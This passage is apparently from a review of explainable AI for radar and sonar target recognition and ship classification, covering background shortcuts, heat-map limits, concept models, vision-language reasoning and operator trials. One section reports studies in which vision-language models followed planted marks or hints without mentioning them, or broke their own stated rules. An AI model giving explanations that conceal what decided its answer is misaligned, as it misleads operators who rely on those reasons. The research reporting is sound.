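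Black patches also distort these figures, because a blacked-out vehicle looks like a shadow and a blacked-out shadow looks almost unchanged. The table therefore probably understates how much the shadow matters.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, turned this kind of test into a single share for each region, using the Shapley value from game theory. It averages what a region adds over every order in which the regions could be revealed. For the background (B), with the vehicle (V) and shadow (S) as the other regions, it is

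φ_B = ⅓ [v(B) − v(none)] + ⅙ [v(BV) − v(V)] + ⅙ [v(BS) − v(S)] + ⅓ [v(BVS) − v(VS)]

where v is the score with only those regions visible. With the accuracies in the table, and assuming 10% when everything is hidden, this gives

⅓ (23 − 10) + ⅙ (65 − 34) + ⅙ (27 − 16) + ⅓ (98 − 33) = 33 points

The vehicle gets 41.5 points and the shadow 13.5, which adds up to the full 88. The background's share is then 38%.

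Li and colleagues used the raw class score instead of accuracy and filled the hidden regions with noise instead of black. Across eight networks, the background's share ranged from 27% to 50%, and the shadow's from 20% to 33%. Anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the network with the largest background share, which had the highest accuracy at 98.2%.

The background reveals the vehicle's class because of how the images were collected. All the vehicles stood on flat grassland, but the height, density and moisture of the vegetation affect the echo. The ratio of vehicle brightness to background brightness varied between classes in much the same way in the training and test images, so a network that learned this pattern would also classify the test images correctly. When Li and colleagues evened out the ratios, the background contributed less to the classification, but the larger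 networks still used its texture.

*Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* (2022) reports the opposite, that its MSTAR network used only information from the target to classify images. That may be true of its network, since the eight networks in Li and colleagues' study differed so much. But the evidence comes from heat maps, which are less reliable on radar images than retraining a network on images with the vehicle removed.

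### The same shortcut in newer data

In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, published in November, Shaya (2026) retrained the networks. Each network was trained and tested on the same kind of masked image, so its training data already included the black patches. Shaya also used ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes.

| Test | Whole image | Background only | Vehicle only | Chance |
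|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

The MSTAR background test left only a frame 16 pixels wide. The 63.3% for ATRNet-STAR may be somewhat inflated because the official test divides the images at random. Shaya warns that images of one vehicle from neighbouring angles are near-duplicates.

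High scores on background alone prove that the background contains useful information, but not that a network shown the whole image uses it. The new scenes provide better evidence that it does. Removing the background there raised accuracy by eight points, so the background had been misleading the network. But it was not the main problem, because accuracy with the background removed still fell from 94.7% in familiar scenes to 30.8% in new ones. Some of this loss may come from ground left around the vehicle, since the visible square was 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle's box was only 45.

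Shaya repeated the tests with SARATR-X, a network already pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. It scored 99.1% on whole MSTAR images, the same as the network pretrained on photographs. With the vehicle removed, SARATR-X scored 79.2% and the other network 73.3%. The usual accuracy figure, measured on whole images, does not show this difference. Shaya recommends publishing the background-only and vehicle-only figures alongside the usual one, which requires two extra training runs.

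### Why a shadow can have no heat

Heat maps should be able to show this kind of dependence for one image, but many of them have a blind spot in radar. Bauer and colleagues applied their nine methods to six networks trained on simulated radar images and tested on real ones. The maps and their faithfulness scores differed between methods, and the researchers found no method that was clearly best.

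One of the methods, integrated gradients, compares the image with a baseline that stands for "nothing there", usually a black image:

heat_i = (x_i − b_i) × average gradient at pixel i between the baseline and the image

Here x_i is the pixel's value in the image and b_i is its value in the baseline. In a shadow, x_i is close to zero. A black baseline sets b_i to zero, so the heat is close to zero however much the network uses the shadow. Methods that cover parts of the image with black, including RISE in its usual form, have the same weakness.

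Bauer and colleagues recommend three other methods for studying shadows. One of them multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value, which seems to bring the problem back. It might be safer to fill the covered region with speckle like that of the surrounding ground, as Belloni and colleagues suggest for future tests.

This matters in sonar too. Cook and Brown, in *Analysis of Shadow Contrast for Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery*, write that people interpret the images by the shape and intensity of the echo and the shadow, and that many recognition algorithms also use both. An operator who saw a heat map that did not highlight the shadow might conclude that the software had ignored it, when the method could not have highlighted the shadow even if the software had used it.

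### Features with a physical meaning

An explanation can instead use quantities that a radar or sonar operator already works with. Shadow length is the simplest. On flat ground, an object's height is

h = s × tan θ

where s is the length of the shadow and θ is the depression angle. A vehicle 2.5 metres high casts a shadow of 9.3 metres at 15°, but only 1.4 metres at 60°. A report could give the height with the measured shadow and the angle, and the operator could check it with a ruler on the screen. On a slope the formula would be wrong, and an operator with a terrain map could see that as well.

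Researchers can also link bright points to parts of a vehicle. Belloni and colleagues rotated all the images of each vehicle type to face the same way, moved a small black square across them and recorded how often the network was still right with the square at each position. The critical area was around the turret for most of the tanks and included the blade for the bulldozer. Grouping the images by orientation showed that the side facing the radar usually mattered most, as the physics predicts. Such maps describe a whole class, so they are more useful to an engineer than to an operator assessing one contact.

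*An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) builds physical scattering components into the classifier's decision process. It argues that earlier designs gave the network interpretable inputs but left the features it used for recognition opaque.

*Explainable underwater target recognition models* (Xu, Jia and Qin, 2025) describes a similar approach for sonar, which used features such as direct reflections and waves that travel round an object's surface. The paper reports that this approach could distinguish spherical shells made of four different materials. Recognising real mines on a cluttered seabed would be much harder.

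Wijeratne, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PAHD*, describe a radar classifier that shows which parts of the image determined the class. It treats the image as a graph in which each pixel is a point linked to its eight neighbours. In each layer, the software averages each point's values with those of its neighbours, then keeps the strongest responses in each small block. To explain a result, it finds the points that contributed most and traces them back to pixels. The commander sees these pixels in red beside the most likely classes and their probabilities.

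The classifier reached 99.2% on MSTAR in January 2024. Wijeratne and colleagues call this the best result in their comparison, but they list one rival at 99.3% in one table and 92.35% in another. A classifier could also reach 99.2% on MSTAR while relying heavily on the background.

In the published examples, the classifier correctly labelled a 2S1 howitzer with a probability of 53%, and the red pixels lay on the vehicle and its shadow. It mislabelled a BTR70 as a BMP2, with a probability of 46% against 39% for the correct label, and a T72 tank as a BRDM2, with 26.6% against 25.4%. In both errors, the red pixels lay mostly in the background. Wijeratne and colleagues advise commanders not to depend on the classifier alone when it has misclassified something, but commanders can't know when it has done so.

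A usable rule would be to distrust any label whose red pixels lie mainly off the vehicle. Wijeratne and colleagues didn't count how often this rule would catch errors or reject correct labels. On MSTAR, it might reject quite a few correct labels because the background often indicates the correct class.

### Heat maps of mines

Research on explaining sonar classifiers is more recent. *Underwater SONAR Image Classification and Analysis using LIME-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes itself as one of the first works in the field. LIME covers random patches of the image, measures how the network's output changes, and fits a weighted sum to those changes, so each patch gets one weight. Van Looy's master's thesis, *Can we trust this prediction?*, compares LIME with Grad-CAM and a related method on classifiers that separate mine-like contacts from other objects on the seabed.

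The main technical comparison is in *Explainable AI Methods for Underwater Mine Warfare* (Richard, Habonneau and colleagues, 2025). A companion paper, *AI Explainability and Acceptance* (2024), applied several methods to networks that classify synthetic aperture sonar images, compared the resulting explanation maps and tested them with operators. According to Xu and colleagues, Richard and colleagues examined how well the explanations match the way sonar operators think. They proposed adding meaning to the maps, for example through fuzzy logic, which works with graded terms such as "fairly long".

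Agreement with operators shows whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful to what the network used. A method that can't show shadows would score badly even if the network had used the shadow as an operator would. Xu and colleagues also cite the view that heat maps show where an underwater classifier responds but hardly reflect the acoustic laws behind the signal.

### Explaining the conditions

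A mine hunter also needs to know where the software would have missed a mine. A heat map can't show this because it needs a contact. The assessment has to be based on the seabed, the viewing angle and the reference data, so it can also cover seabed where the software found no contact.

*Terrain characterisation for online adaptability of automated sonar processing* (Guerneve, Loizou and colleagues, 2024), from the company SeeByte, describes a way to estimate the probability of detecting a mine on each part of the seabed by adding simulated mines to the real sonar image. The software estimates the shape of the seabed, places a 3D model of a mine on it and calculates the echo and shadow. A neural network then makes the result look like the output of the sonar in use. The recognition software searches the altered image, and a map records which simulated mines it found. This is repeated many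 times with the mines in random positions, and the results are averaged to give the probabilities. The process takes between half a second and a minute per image, which is fast enough to run on the vehicle.

The map changes what an empty result means. Suppose each patch of seabed has a 5% chance of containing a mine, and the software reports nothing in two of them. On flat sand, where it finds 95% of the simulated mines, the chance that it missed a real one is

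(0.05 × 0.05) / (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95) ≈ 0.3%

Where there is marine growth, it finds 45%, and the same calculation gives 2.8%, about ten times as much. Without the map, both patches would look equally clear.

The probabilities depend on how realistic the simulated mines are. A real mine that is half buried or covered in growth may be harder to find than a simulated one. The result also depends on the vehicle's heading. Guerneve and colleagues found that a complete picture needs two passes at right angles.

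Their other method describes the conditions in words. Software groups patches of seabed, each three metres square, by how similar they look. An operator then looks at typical examples and names each group, for instance "flat", "sand ripples" or "marine growth". On six simulated seabeds, the sorting was 85% precise, and acoustic artefacts caused most of the errors. The names give the operator a reason as well as a probability, and the operator can check them against the image. A network that labels the seabed can also be wrong, and *Interpretable AI to identify biases and build trust with end users* (Arhant, 2024) proposes heat maps and uncertainty estimates for checking such a network.

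The idea of such a warning dates back at least to *Towards Real-Time Search Planning in Subsea Environments* (2017), which used the strength of the background echo to divide the seabed near Boston Harbor into easy, moderate and difficult areas for mine hunting. It only assumed that these areas matched mine-hunting performance, whereas SeeByte's first method measures the software's performance directly. SeeByte has also connected its map to the vehicle's planning software, so far only in simulation, so that the vehicle goes back over the weak areas at the end of a mission.

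For radar, the viewing angle may be the most useful condition to report. Shaya trained networks on the same number of images per class but at different depression angles. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° from the test angle, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Training at more angles didn't help unless one of them was closer to the test angle.

The network was less accurate on vehicles with a gap in their reference data when other vehicles had no gap. With a 45° gap for all 40 types, accuracy was 22.4%. When 30 of the types also had training images at the test angle, accuracy for the other ten fell to 9.0%, and the network assigned 89.5% of their images to one of the 30. It had apparently learned that any image from that angle must show one of those 30. Because the software usually did well at this angle, an operator would have little reason to suspect the label.

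Shaya proposes calculating the angle gap for each candidate vehicle and passing the image to an analyst when the gap is large. This requires only the collection angle, which the system already has, and the list of reference images. The paper doesn't test the rule. It also calls the wrong labels confident but reports only how often they occurred, not their confidence scores, so a low score might have flagged some of them.

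## Reasons given in words

A written reason can name the harpoon gun on a ship's bow, whereas a heat map can only mark the bow. It can also name something that is missing, such as a radar dome. The way the software produces a written reason affects how much an operator learns from checking it.

### Ship classifiers built on named parts

US Navy researchers worked with reasons of this kind long before neural networks took over the task. *Probabilistic Reasoning About Ship Images*, a paper from the 1980s that went online in 2013, describes a prototype for ten classes of warship that are often difficult to tell apart. Booker and Hota had an expert rate how reliably each feature of each class shows up in an image, from 0 (never) to 10 (always). These are the ratings for the stern, seen from above:

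| Class | Square | Round | Tapered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Belknap, Leahy | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Sverdlov | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Bainbridge, California, Coontz, Long Beach, Truxtun | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Forrest Sherman | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The operator reports what is visible, and the program uses an inference network to calculate how well each class fits. Probabilities in the network link each observation to a feature, each feature to a part of the ship and each part to a class. In a simplified example, a rating of 10 counts as a probability of 1 and all ten classes start equally likely. If the operator reports a round stern, Belknap and Leahy get 21% each, the five classes in the fourth row get 11% each and Forrest Sherman gets 4%. If the operator looks again and decides the stern is square, Virginia rises to 83%.

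The program also chose its next question by dividing the expected change in the result by the effort needed to find the answer. It ranked the correct class first for 85 of 101 images of mediocre quality.

*A Study of Scaling Issues in Bayesian Belief Networks for Ship Classification* (Musman and Chang, 1993) describes a later Navy prototype that extracted the features itself and covered more than 200 types of ship. The software moved from broad categories to narrow ones until the evidence could no longer separate the candidates, then gave the analyst the most specific result it had reached. The researchers based the categories on a ship's mission or military capability so that a partial result would still mean something to the analyst.

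For each known type, the software also compared the explanation that the ship belonged to that type with a catch-all called "Other", under which every mismatch was equally likely. If "Other" explained the evidence better than every known type did, the software concluded that the ship was none of them, an option that softmax lacks.

This comparison helped once, when the software ranked the correct type clearly ahead of the rest, but its lead over "Other" was smaller than it should have been for such a good image. When the researchers looked more closely, they found that someone had removed one of the ship's masts. Another time, the software's result differed from the log book used as the correct answer, and the log book turned out to be wrong.

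These are two anecdotes, and Musman and Chang write that they had not been able to analyse performance in detail. The prototype used about 15 features, which usually weren't enough for a complete classification, and its feature extraction often behaved differently from the human interpreters they had modelled it on.

Even with named features, the final number may not mean what an analyst expects. Suppose someone sees one lit porthole at night, 30% of the way along the hull. One ship has portholes at 20% and 40%, and another has only one, at 40%. A standard Bayesian calculation makes the first ship twice as likely, because two of its portholes could explain the light. An analyst who compares only the best explanation for each ship would consider them equally likely. Musman and Chang changed the calculation to match the analyst's reasoning.

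### Two sources for the same sentence

In the Navy systems, the software computes the label from the named features. In many newer systems, a model gives a label and then writes reasons for it. Both could produce the sentence "This is a Belknap because the stern is round". If the stern is not round, a Navy system has computed the label from a wrong feature, whereas a newer system has written a wrong reason that may not be what led to the label.

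Suppose the operator sees that the stern is square. If the software computed the label from the features, the label now has less support, and the operator can correct the feature and get a new label. If the model wrote the reason separately, the operator knows only that the sentence is false. The label may still be right, because the model may have based it on the funnel.

If the operator can see that the stern really is round, this confirms one step of the first system's calculation, but for the second system it confirms only a fact about the ship, which the model may not have used.

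Models that write out their reasoning before they answer fall in between. The text can influence the answer because the model processes its own earlier words. But the model also processes the whole image, so the answer need not follow from the text.

### Concept-based models

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) gave its name to a neural version of the first design. One network estimates a set of named concepts from the image, and a second stage computes the label from those estimates alone:

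c = g(x), y = f(c)

Here x is the image, c is the list of concept values and y is the label. A person can overwrite a value in c and recalculate the label with f. However, engineers have to label every training image with its concepts as well as its class.

Such a model might have helped with the Kulmbach-class ship that a classifier mistook for a Hameln. If the screen showed "spherical dome 0.2, diagonal hull line 0.9" beside the label "Hameln", an operator who could see the dome would change 0.2 to 1, and the label should then change to "Kulmbach". For a real Hameln, the screen could give the absence of a dome as the reason, which a heat map can't show.

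All this assumes that the concept values contain only the concepts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) explains that training often adds other information about the image to them, because this makes the label more accurate. The dome value might be 0.03 for ships with grey hulls and 0.07 for those with white hulls. An operator would read both as "no dome", but the second stage could use the difference to separate warships from coastguard vessels. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) therefore warns against reading a concept value as the probability that the concept is present.

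Leakage can also make corrections backfire. If the operator replaces 0.07 with a clean 0, the hidden information about the hull disappears and the label may get worse. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this effect and measures leakage as surplus accuracy:

leakage = max( accuracy of the model − best accuracy possible from the true concepts, 0 )

If perfect knowledge of the concepts would allow at most 80% accuracy and the model reaches 92%, the other 12 percentage points must come from other information. Finding no excess doesn't rule out leakage, since a poor model can leak and still score below 80%.

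*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that accurate concept values don't rule out leakage either. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses one remedy, which is to round every concept to yes or no before computing the label. Both dome values would then become "no". An operator can also read a yes or no more easily than 0.07.

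### Explaining one network with another

Engineers can't always rebuild the recognition software, for example when a vendor keeps its workings secret. For such cases, Stramandinoli, Israelsen and colleagues at Raytheon propose training a second network, called a surrogate, on the inputs and outputs of the first and explaining the surrogate instead (*User-intuitive Explanations for Increasing the Transparency of Autonomous Agents*, about 2022). They would then link the surrogate's internal features to terms that an operator knows, perhaps with a knowledge graph, which is a database of terms and the relations between them. They call this step semantic alignment.

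They built a prototype of only the first step, using satellite images of aircraft labelled with features such as the number of engines and tail fins. The engine-counting network's Grad-CAM maps often highlighted the wings, tail and engines, but some highlighted the edge of the picture. The researchers write that the tail-fin network didn't seem to work correctly. They also trained the surrogates on the dataset's labels, not on another system's outputs, so the maps explain only the surrogates.

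A properly trained surrogate could still mislead, because it might learn to give the same labels as the original for different reasons. For example, it might classify a radar image using the vehicle when the original relies on the ground around it.

Another method, TCAV, tests a term on the original network, but needs access to its internal values. People collect example images with and without a feature, such as a helicopter deck, and the software finds the direction v in the internal values that separates the two groups. For a new image, it calculates

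sensitivity = (gradient of the class score) · v

A positive result means a shift towards "helicopter deck" would raise the score. Stramandinoli and colleagues object that people must choose and label the examples, so the method can't reveal a feature that nobody thought of. A successor called ACE groups similar pieces of images automatically, but there may be no word for what a group has in common.

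### IFShip

Vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text, can write reasons without any of this machinery. In *IFShip*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained such a model to classify 16 types of ship and explain each result step by step.

Eight people who knew ships well helped prepare the training text. The team listed the visible features of each ship type. The language model GPT-4 described the viewing conditions in each of 16,876 images, and people filled in a template with the ship's type and the listed features that were visible. GPT-4 then received these descriptions, which already gave the ship's type, without the image. It wrote a dialogue as if it could see the ship, ending with the type and the reasons for it. People checked the dialogues against the images.

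IFShip first checks whether an image is good enough to classify. It rejected 398 of 2,053 test images and classified 94.0% of the rest correctly. When it had to classify all of them, its accuracy was 85.4%, compared with 82.3% for the best other method. These figures imply that it classified only about half of the rejected images correctly, so the images it rejected were ones it was more likely to get wrong. But it rejected none of 4,534 satellite images from another collection, and its accuracy fell to 67.0%.

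The paper's accuracy figures for individual ship types are easy to misread. Its accuracy table gives 100% for landing ships in the main test when IFShip classified every image. The separate reliability score for landing ships, which in this case is the percentage classified correctly minus the percentage classified incorrectly, is 23%, so IFShip recognised only 61% of them. The 100% seems to mean that every ship it called a landing ship was one.

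IFShip probably relied heavily on something beyond the listed features, perhaps the ships' proportions. The list is identical for cruisers, destroyers and frigates, and for all eight civilian types it contains only "bow" and "stern". A classifier that knew only which listed features a ship has could do no better on the three warship types than by always answering "destroyer", which would be right for 169 of 414 test images, or 41%. The reliability scores imply that IFShip was right for about 320, or 77%. The comparison is rough, because a feature may be visible more often on one type than on another.

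To score interpretability, Guo and colleagues had GPT-4 write reference captions and answers to questions about the test images, which people then corrected. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged whether IFShip's text covered the same content. IFShip's captions passed 92% of the time according to GPT-3.5 and 77% according to GPT-4, and its answers passed 32% and 40% of the time, respectively. These scores measure how well IFShip's text agrees with the reference text, but not whether the features it describes affected the label.

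In the published example of an IFShip training dialogue, the last answer gives the ship's type before the reasons. If IFShip answers in the same order, those reasons can't have influenced the label. Training on the detailed dialogues did make the model more accurate, since a version trained on the same images with simpler text reached only 68.5%. But that doesn't show that the model relies on its stated reasons when it classifies a new ship.

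### Newer models for satellite images

Vision-language models for satellite and aerial images have since improved, mostly on general questions about a scene. *Semantic-Aware Ship Detection with Vision-Language Integration* (2025) notes that the models' training data lacks fine detail on ships. Researchers often call these models' reasoning "faithful" when it matches the image, whether or not it reflects what the model computed.

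*Towards Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (2025) trains a model on written reasoning anchored to known facts about each image. Every step is meant to rest on visible evidence. A second round of training steers the model towards correct final answers. According to *RS-HyRe-R1* (2026), most current reasoning models in this field learn mainly from rewards for the final answer. Such rewards give a correct answer the same score whether the reason is true or invented. *GeoReason* (2026) adds training for logical consistency between the reasoning and the answer.

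Training a model to write out its reasoning can make its answers worse. In *Asking like Socrates*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) compared a general model with six versions that other teams had trained to reason. On one set of questions about satellite images, the general model scored 67.2% and five of the six scored lower, two of them just over 40%. The researchers call this pseudo reasoning and attribute it to a single coarse look at a very large image.

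To make their own training text, they had one model that could not see the image question another that could. To find a ship's heading, the first model might ask whether there is a ship and then which way the wake points, and infer that the ship is heading the opposite way. Its answer depends on the replies because it has no other access to the image. The finished model, which scored 75.2%, sees the image throughout, so its answers no longer have to depend on the text.

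*Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of false reasons produced by models. One model described a swing with a triangular roof that wasn't there, and another overlooked cars entering a car park. The researchers trained a detector to find such errors and used it to train a model to correct them. The model rewrote only the reasoning if the answer was right, and the answer as well if it was wrong.

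Their largest model averaged 72.2 across four tests, compared with 68.9 for the model they started from, but its score on one test fell from 62.1 to 57.5. These scores measure the answers, not the reasons. Rewriting the reasons while keeping the answer should make the text match the image more closely, but it also trains the model to fit reasons to an answer it already has.

### The case for reasons the model did not use

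A written reason might help an operator even if it played no part in the label. The argument has four premises:

1. The operator has to decide what the contact is, not how the software works.
2. The operator can check a statement such as "there is a spherical dome on the superstructure" by looking at the image.
3. If the feature is more common on the named type than on the alternatives, its presence is evidence for that type, whatever led the software to mention it.
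4. The operator might not have noticed the feature, or might not have known that it mattered.

If all four hold, a true statement can improve the decision. The third premise is the same odds calculation as for rare military vessels, with the dome in place of the flag:

odds after = odds before × P(dome | Kulmbach) / P(dome | Hameln)

A reason given in words doesn't show the model's inner workings. A reason the model didn't use can even be more useful to the operator than one it did. For example, the stated reason may be a dome. If the model relied on the dome, its confidence already takes the dome into account, and an operator who treats the dome as further evidence counts it twice. If the model relied on something else, the dome is new evidence, but the operator can't tell which is the case.

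The second premise fails for most radar images and for anything too blurred to check. The third fails less noticeably. For the Kulmbach ship that the classifier labelled "Hameln", a model could have written "diagonal line on the hull". This is true and easy to check, but both classes have the line, so the ratio in the formula is 1 and the statement is not evidence for either class. With IFShip's feature list, the same could happen whenever the model confuses a cruiser with a frigate. When two types look alike, a model that mentions only supporting features will nearly always find a true one. A reason is much more useful if it also names the alternative, as in "no dome, which a Kulmbach would have".

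The argument also covers only the contact on the screen, so a correct statement about a dome gives the operator no reason to trust the next label.

### Omitted and invented reasons

Written reasoning often leaves out what decided the answer. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) asked small vision-language models about the colour of polygons and added marks to the image that endorsed a wrong option. In 50 scenes that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered correctly without the marks, it chose the endorsed wrong option 44 times when they were added. In 40 of those cases, its explanation didn't mention the marks.

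When a misleading text hint was added to the marks on the image, the model followed it in 49 scenes, and only six of its explanations mentioned neither cue. The model mentioned the cues more often than with the marks alone, but it was less accurate. Most explanations mentioned only the text, and eight of the 49 mentioned the marks. In another test, the text attributed the suggestion to an earlier annotator who might be wrong. The model mentioned this in most cases but still chose the wrong answer in 43 of 49 scenes. Reconnaissance images often carry boxes and labels from earlier processing, which could presumably have the same effect.

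A newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, followed the marks in only 8 of 48 scenes, but in 24 when the text agreed with them. Asking for evidence first did not reliably help. On 40 polygon scenes, it stopped Qwen2.5-VL-7B from omitting the cues, but the number of wrong answers stayed at 39. On recoloured photographs, the error rate rose from 83% to 95%.

Models trained to reason may disclose more of what influenced their answers. In a text-only test, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue in 59% of the cases where the cue had changed its answer, compared with 7% for a similar model without that training. In the other 41% of cases, a reader of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning would not learn what changed the answer.

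A model can also give a rule and then break it. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) asked models and people how much of a drawing must be coloured before they would call the object that colour, then showed them partly coloured drawings. For objects with a typical colour, GPT-5-mini broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases. In one case, it set the minimum at 50%, noted that the apple was mostly white and still answered "red". The 173 people kept to their rules, except that they overestimated how much of a drawing was coloured. The models could estimate the coloured share accurately, so misjudging it doesn't explain their mistakes.

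Four of the five models also named a typical colour for 15% to 25% of these objects when the drawing had no colour, but Claude Opus 4.6 never did. The equivalent error at sea would be to report a gun turret because frigates usually have one. An operator who zoomed in on a sharp image would catch the error, but on a blurred one might accept the model's report.

Engineers can test for this dependence before they install a model. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, altered the visual and written steps in models' reasoning and measured how much the answers changed. They found that the visual steps in particular lacked faithfulness. To test a ship label, engineers could paint out the dome in the picture and, separately, delete the sentence about the dome from the reasoning before the model gives its label. If only the first change affects the label, the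 model uses the dome but not the sentence. If neither does, the label probably depends on something the explanation doesn't mention.

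## How explanations affect operators

An explanation helps on a mission if operators who see it accept more of the software's correct results and reject more of its wrong ones. Even an accurate description of the software's calculation may not have this effect. Researchers have tested for it using sonar images of mines, photographs of a shoreline and simulated ship tracks, with mixed results.

### Appropriate reliance

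Appropriate reliance means accepting the system's result when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Operators can fall short of this through automation bias, which is accepting a wrong result because a machine produced it, or through unwarranted rejection, which is discarding a right one.

Two rates describe how well an operator does. A is the share of right results that the operator accepts, and R is the share of wrong results that the operator replaces with the correct answer. If the system is right in a share q of cases, then

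share of correct decisions = q × A + (1 − q) × R

An operator who accepts everything has A = 1 and R = 0, so the formula gives q, the same result the software would have achieved alone.

An operator who accepts a wrong result might have made the same mistake without help, so accepting it isn't always automation bias. To tell the difference, researchers can ask for the operator's own answer first or include a group that gets no help. Zhang and colleagues included such a group in their trial of prediction sets. On hard images, people who saw only the classifier's top label did worse than people with no help, presumably because some of them followed a wrong label when they would have answered correctly on their own.

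Laws that require a person to oversee automated decisions depend on that person's ability to tell good suggestions from bad ones. *Predicting without explaining, or when algorithmic opacity muddies the waters*, by LINC, the innovation laboratory of the French data-protection authority, discusses two obstacles to such oversight, bias in how far users trust a system and the opacity of its suggestions. An explanation directly addresses the opacity, but it can make the bias worse.

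### Why trust is the wrong measure

Many studies ask participants how much they trust the system and treat a higher score as a success. An invented example with 100 contacts and two possible labels shows the problem:

| | Plain result | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right results accepted (of 80) | 70 | 76 |
| Wrong results accepted (of 20) | 10 | 16 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 80 | 80 |

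With the explanation, the operator accepts 92 results instead of 80, and a questionnaire would probably show more trust. The number of correct decisions is the same, but the operator now accepts six more wrong results. If those are mines that the software labelled as rocks, the explanation has made the outcome worse.

A fall in trust is just as hard to interpret, because it would help operators who had been accepting too many of the system's results but harm those who had been rejecting too many. People may also use a system they distrust. Chan (2017), in *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain*, points out that they may ignore its recommendation and still decide correctly with the help of the information it displays.

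Trust is still a central measure in newer maritime work. *From Sea to System* (Jirak, Maes et al., 2025) describes a survey in which seafarers look at radar images of situations such as a possible collision and suggest what to do. They then see what a "maritime assistant" would do and which feature influenced it most. Because the seafarers answer first, the researchers could check whether the assistant changes anyone's mind. But the questionnaires that follow cover satisfaction, trust and willingness to adopt such systems, which would not show whether the seafarers' new answers were better.

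### Mine hunters with heat maps

French researchers tested heat maps on the operators who would use them. They described the trials in *A Deep SAS ATR explainability framework assessment* and again, in 2024, in *AI Explainability and Acceptance*. The operators classified synthetic aperture sonar images with several levels of assistance, from none to the software's result with a heat map explaining it. The researchers measured the probability of classification, the probability of a false alarm and the time taken, and asked the operators for their opinions.

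The heat maps did not improve the quality of the classifications, and they slowed the operators down, but half the operators saw some use in them.

If a heat map adds five seconds to each decision, a survey of 1,000 contacts takes almost an hour and a half longer. The trials did not find that the maps prevented mistakes, which might have justified the delay.

The result could have several causes. Mine hunters already look at the echo and the shadow, so they may learn nothing new from a map that highlights the echo. Many heat-map methods also can't highlight a shadow, so operators may have spent time wondering why the software didn't seem to use it. Finally, the maps for wrong labels may have looked much like the maps for right ones.

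The operators who liked the maps may have valued something the trials didn't measure, such as a sense of what the classifier responds to. The researchers started from the premise that mine-warfare operators still hardly accept ATR, although it performs nearly as well as human experts. A heat map could make operators more willing to accept the software without making their decisions more accurate. Whether greater acceptance is desirable depends on how often operators currently reject correct results.

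### Matching the shoreline at Plymouth

In *Deep Visual Place Recognition for Shoreline Navigation*, Thomas (2025) tested explanations of a match between two places. The system, meant to help vessels that have lost satellite navigation, compares a new photograph of the coast with stored ones and returns the position where a similar one was taken. The photographs came from the Mayflower Autonomous Ship, an uncrewed vessel that made seven recorded runs in and around Plymouth Sound in March and April 2022. Land fills only about 5% of the average photograph.

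Three groups of 50 adults in the UK took part online, and each person judged 18 matches. Everyone saw the new photograph, the stored one and a map marking where the stored one was taken. The second group also saw a heat map. The third group first saw the software's outline of the land, painted in red over the new photograph, and could correct it by hand before the software searched for a match.

The heat map is based on Score-CAM, a method that combines ideas from Grad-CAM and RISE. Score-CAM enlarges each feature map to the size of the image and uses it as a mask. It then runs the masked image through the network and uses the resulting score as the weight of that feature map:

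heat = Σ_k s_k · A_k

Here A_k is feature map k and s_k is the score of the image masked with it. In a classifier, s_k is a class score. Thomas adapted the method to matching, so the heat map highlights the parts of the stored photograph that resemble the new one. The new photograph had no heat map, so participants couldn't see which of its features the software had matched to a highlighted headland.

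A third of the matches were correct and ranked first by the software, a third were the lowest-ranked correct ones, and a third were wrong. For the first six questions, a small circle on the map showed roughly where the vessel was. The next six had a larger circle, and the last six had none. Participants could have spotted a wrong match without comparing the pictures if its stored position was far outside the small circle. Everyone also saw the circles in the same order, so the effect of removing them can't be separated from the effects of practice and fatigue.

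For each match, participants said whether they would accept it, how confident they were in that decision, and how they rated the system on six aspects of trust and distrust. Thomas used the first two answers to calculate two ratios. The first divides harmful acceptance by justified rejection, and the second divides harmful rejection by justified acceptance, so a value above 1 is a bad sign for either. Someone who accepted two of six wrong matches and rejected four would have a first ratio of roughly 2/4 = 0.5. For a single circle size, the ratio would be based on only about two wrong matches per person. Participants also didn't give their own position first, so the ratios can't show whether the software changed their minds.

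### The printed significance tests

Thomas reports that the circles, the quality of the match and the type of help all had statistically significant effects. The tests were multivariate analyses of variance (MANOVA), which compare groups on several measures at once, but the printed figures don't fit such a comparison.

| Factor | Measures | Wilks' lambda | Pillai's trace | Numerator degrees of freedom, printed | Expected for three groups |
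|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 ratios | 0.6159 | 0.3841 | 2 | 4 |
| Type of help | 2 ratios | 0.6988 | 0.3012 | 2 | 4 |
| Circle | 6 ratings | 0.1675 | 0.8325 | 6 | 12 |
| Match quality | 6 ratings | 0.1550 | 0.8450 | 6 | 12 |
| Type of help | 6 ratings | 0.1540 | 0.8460 | 6 | 12 |

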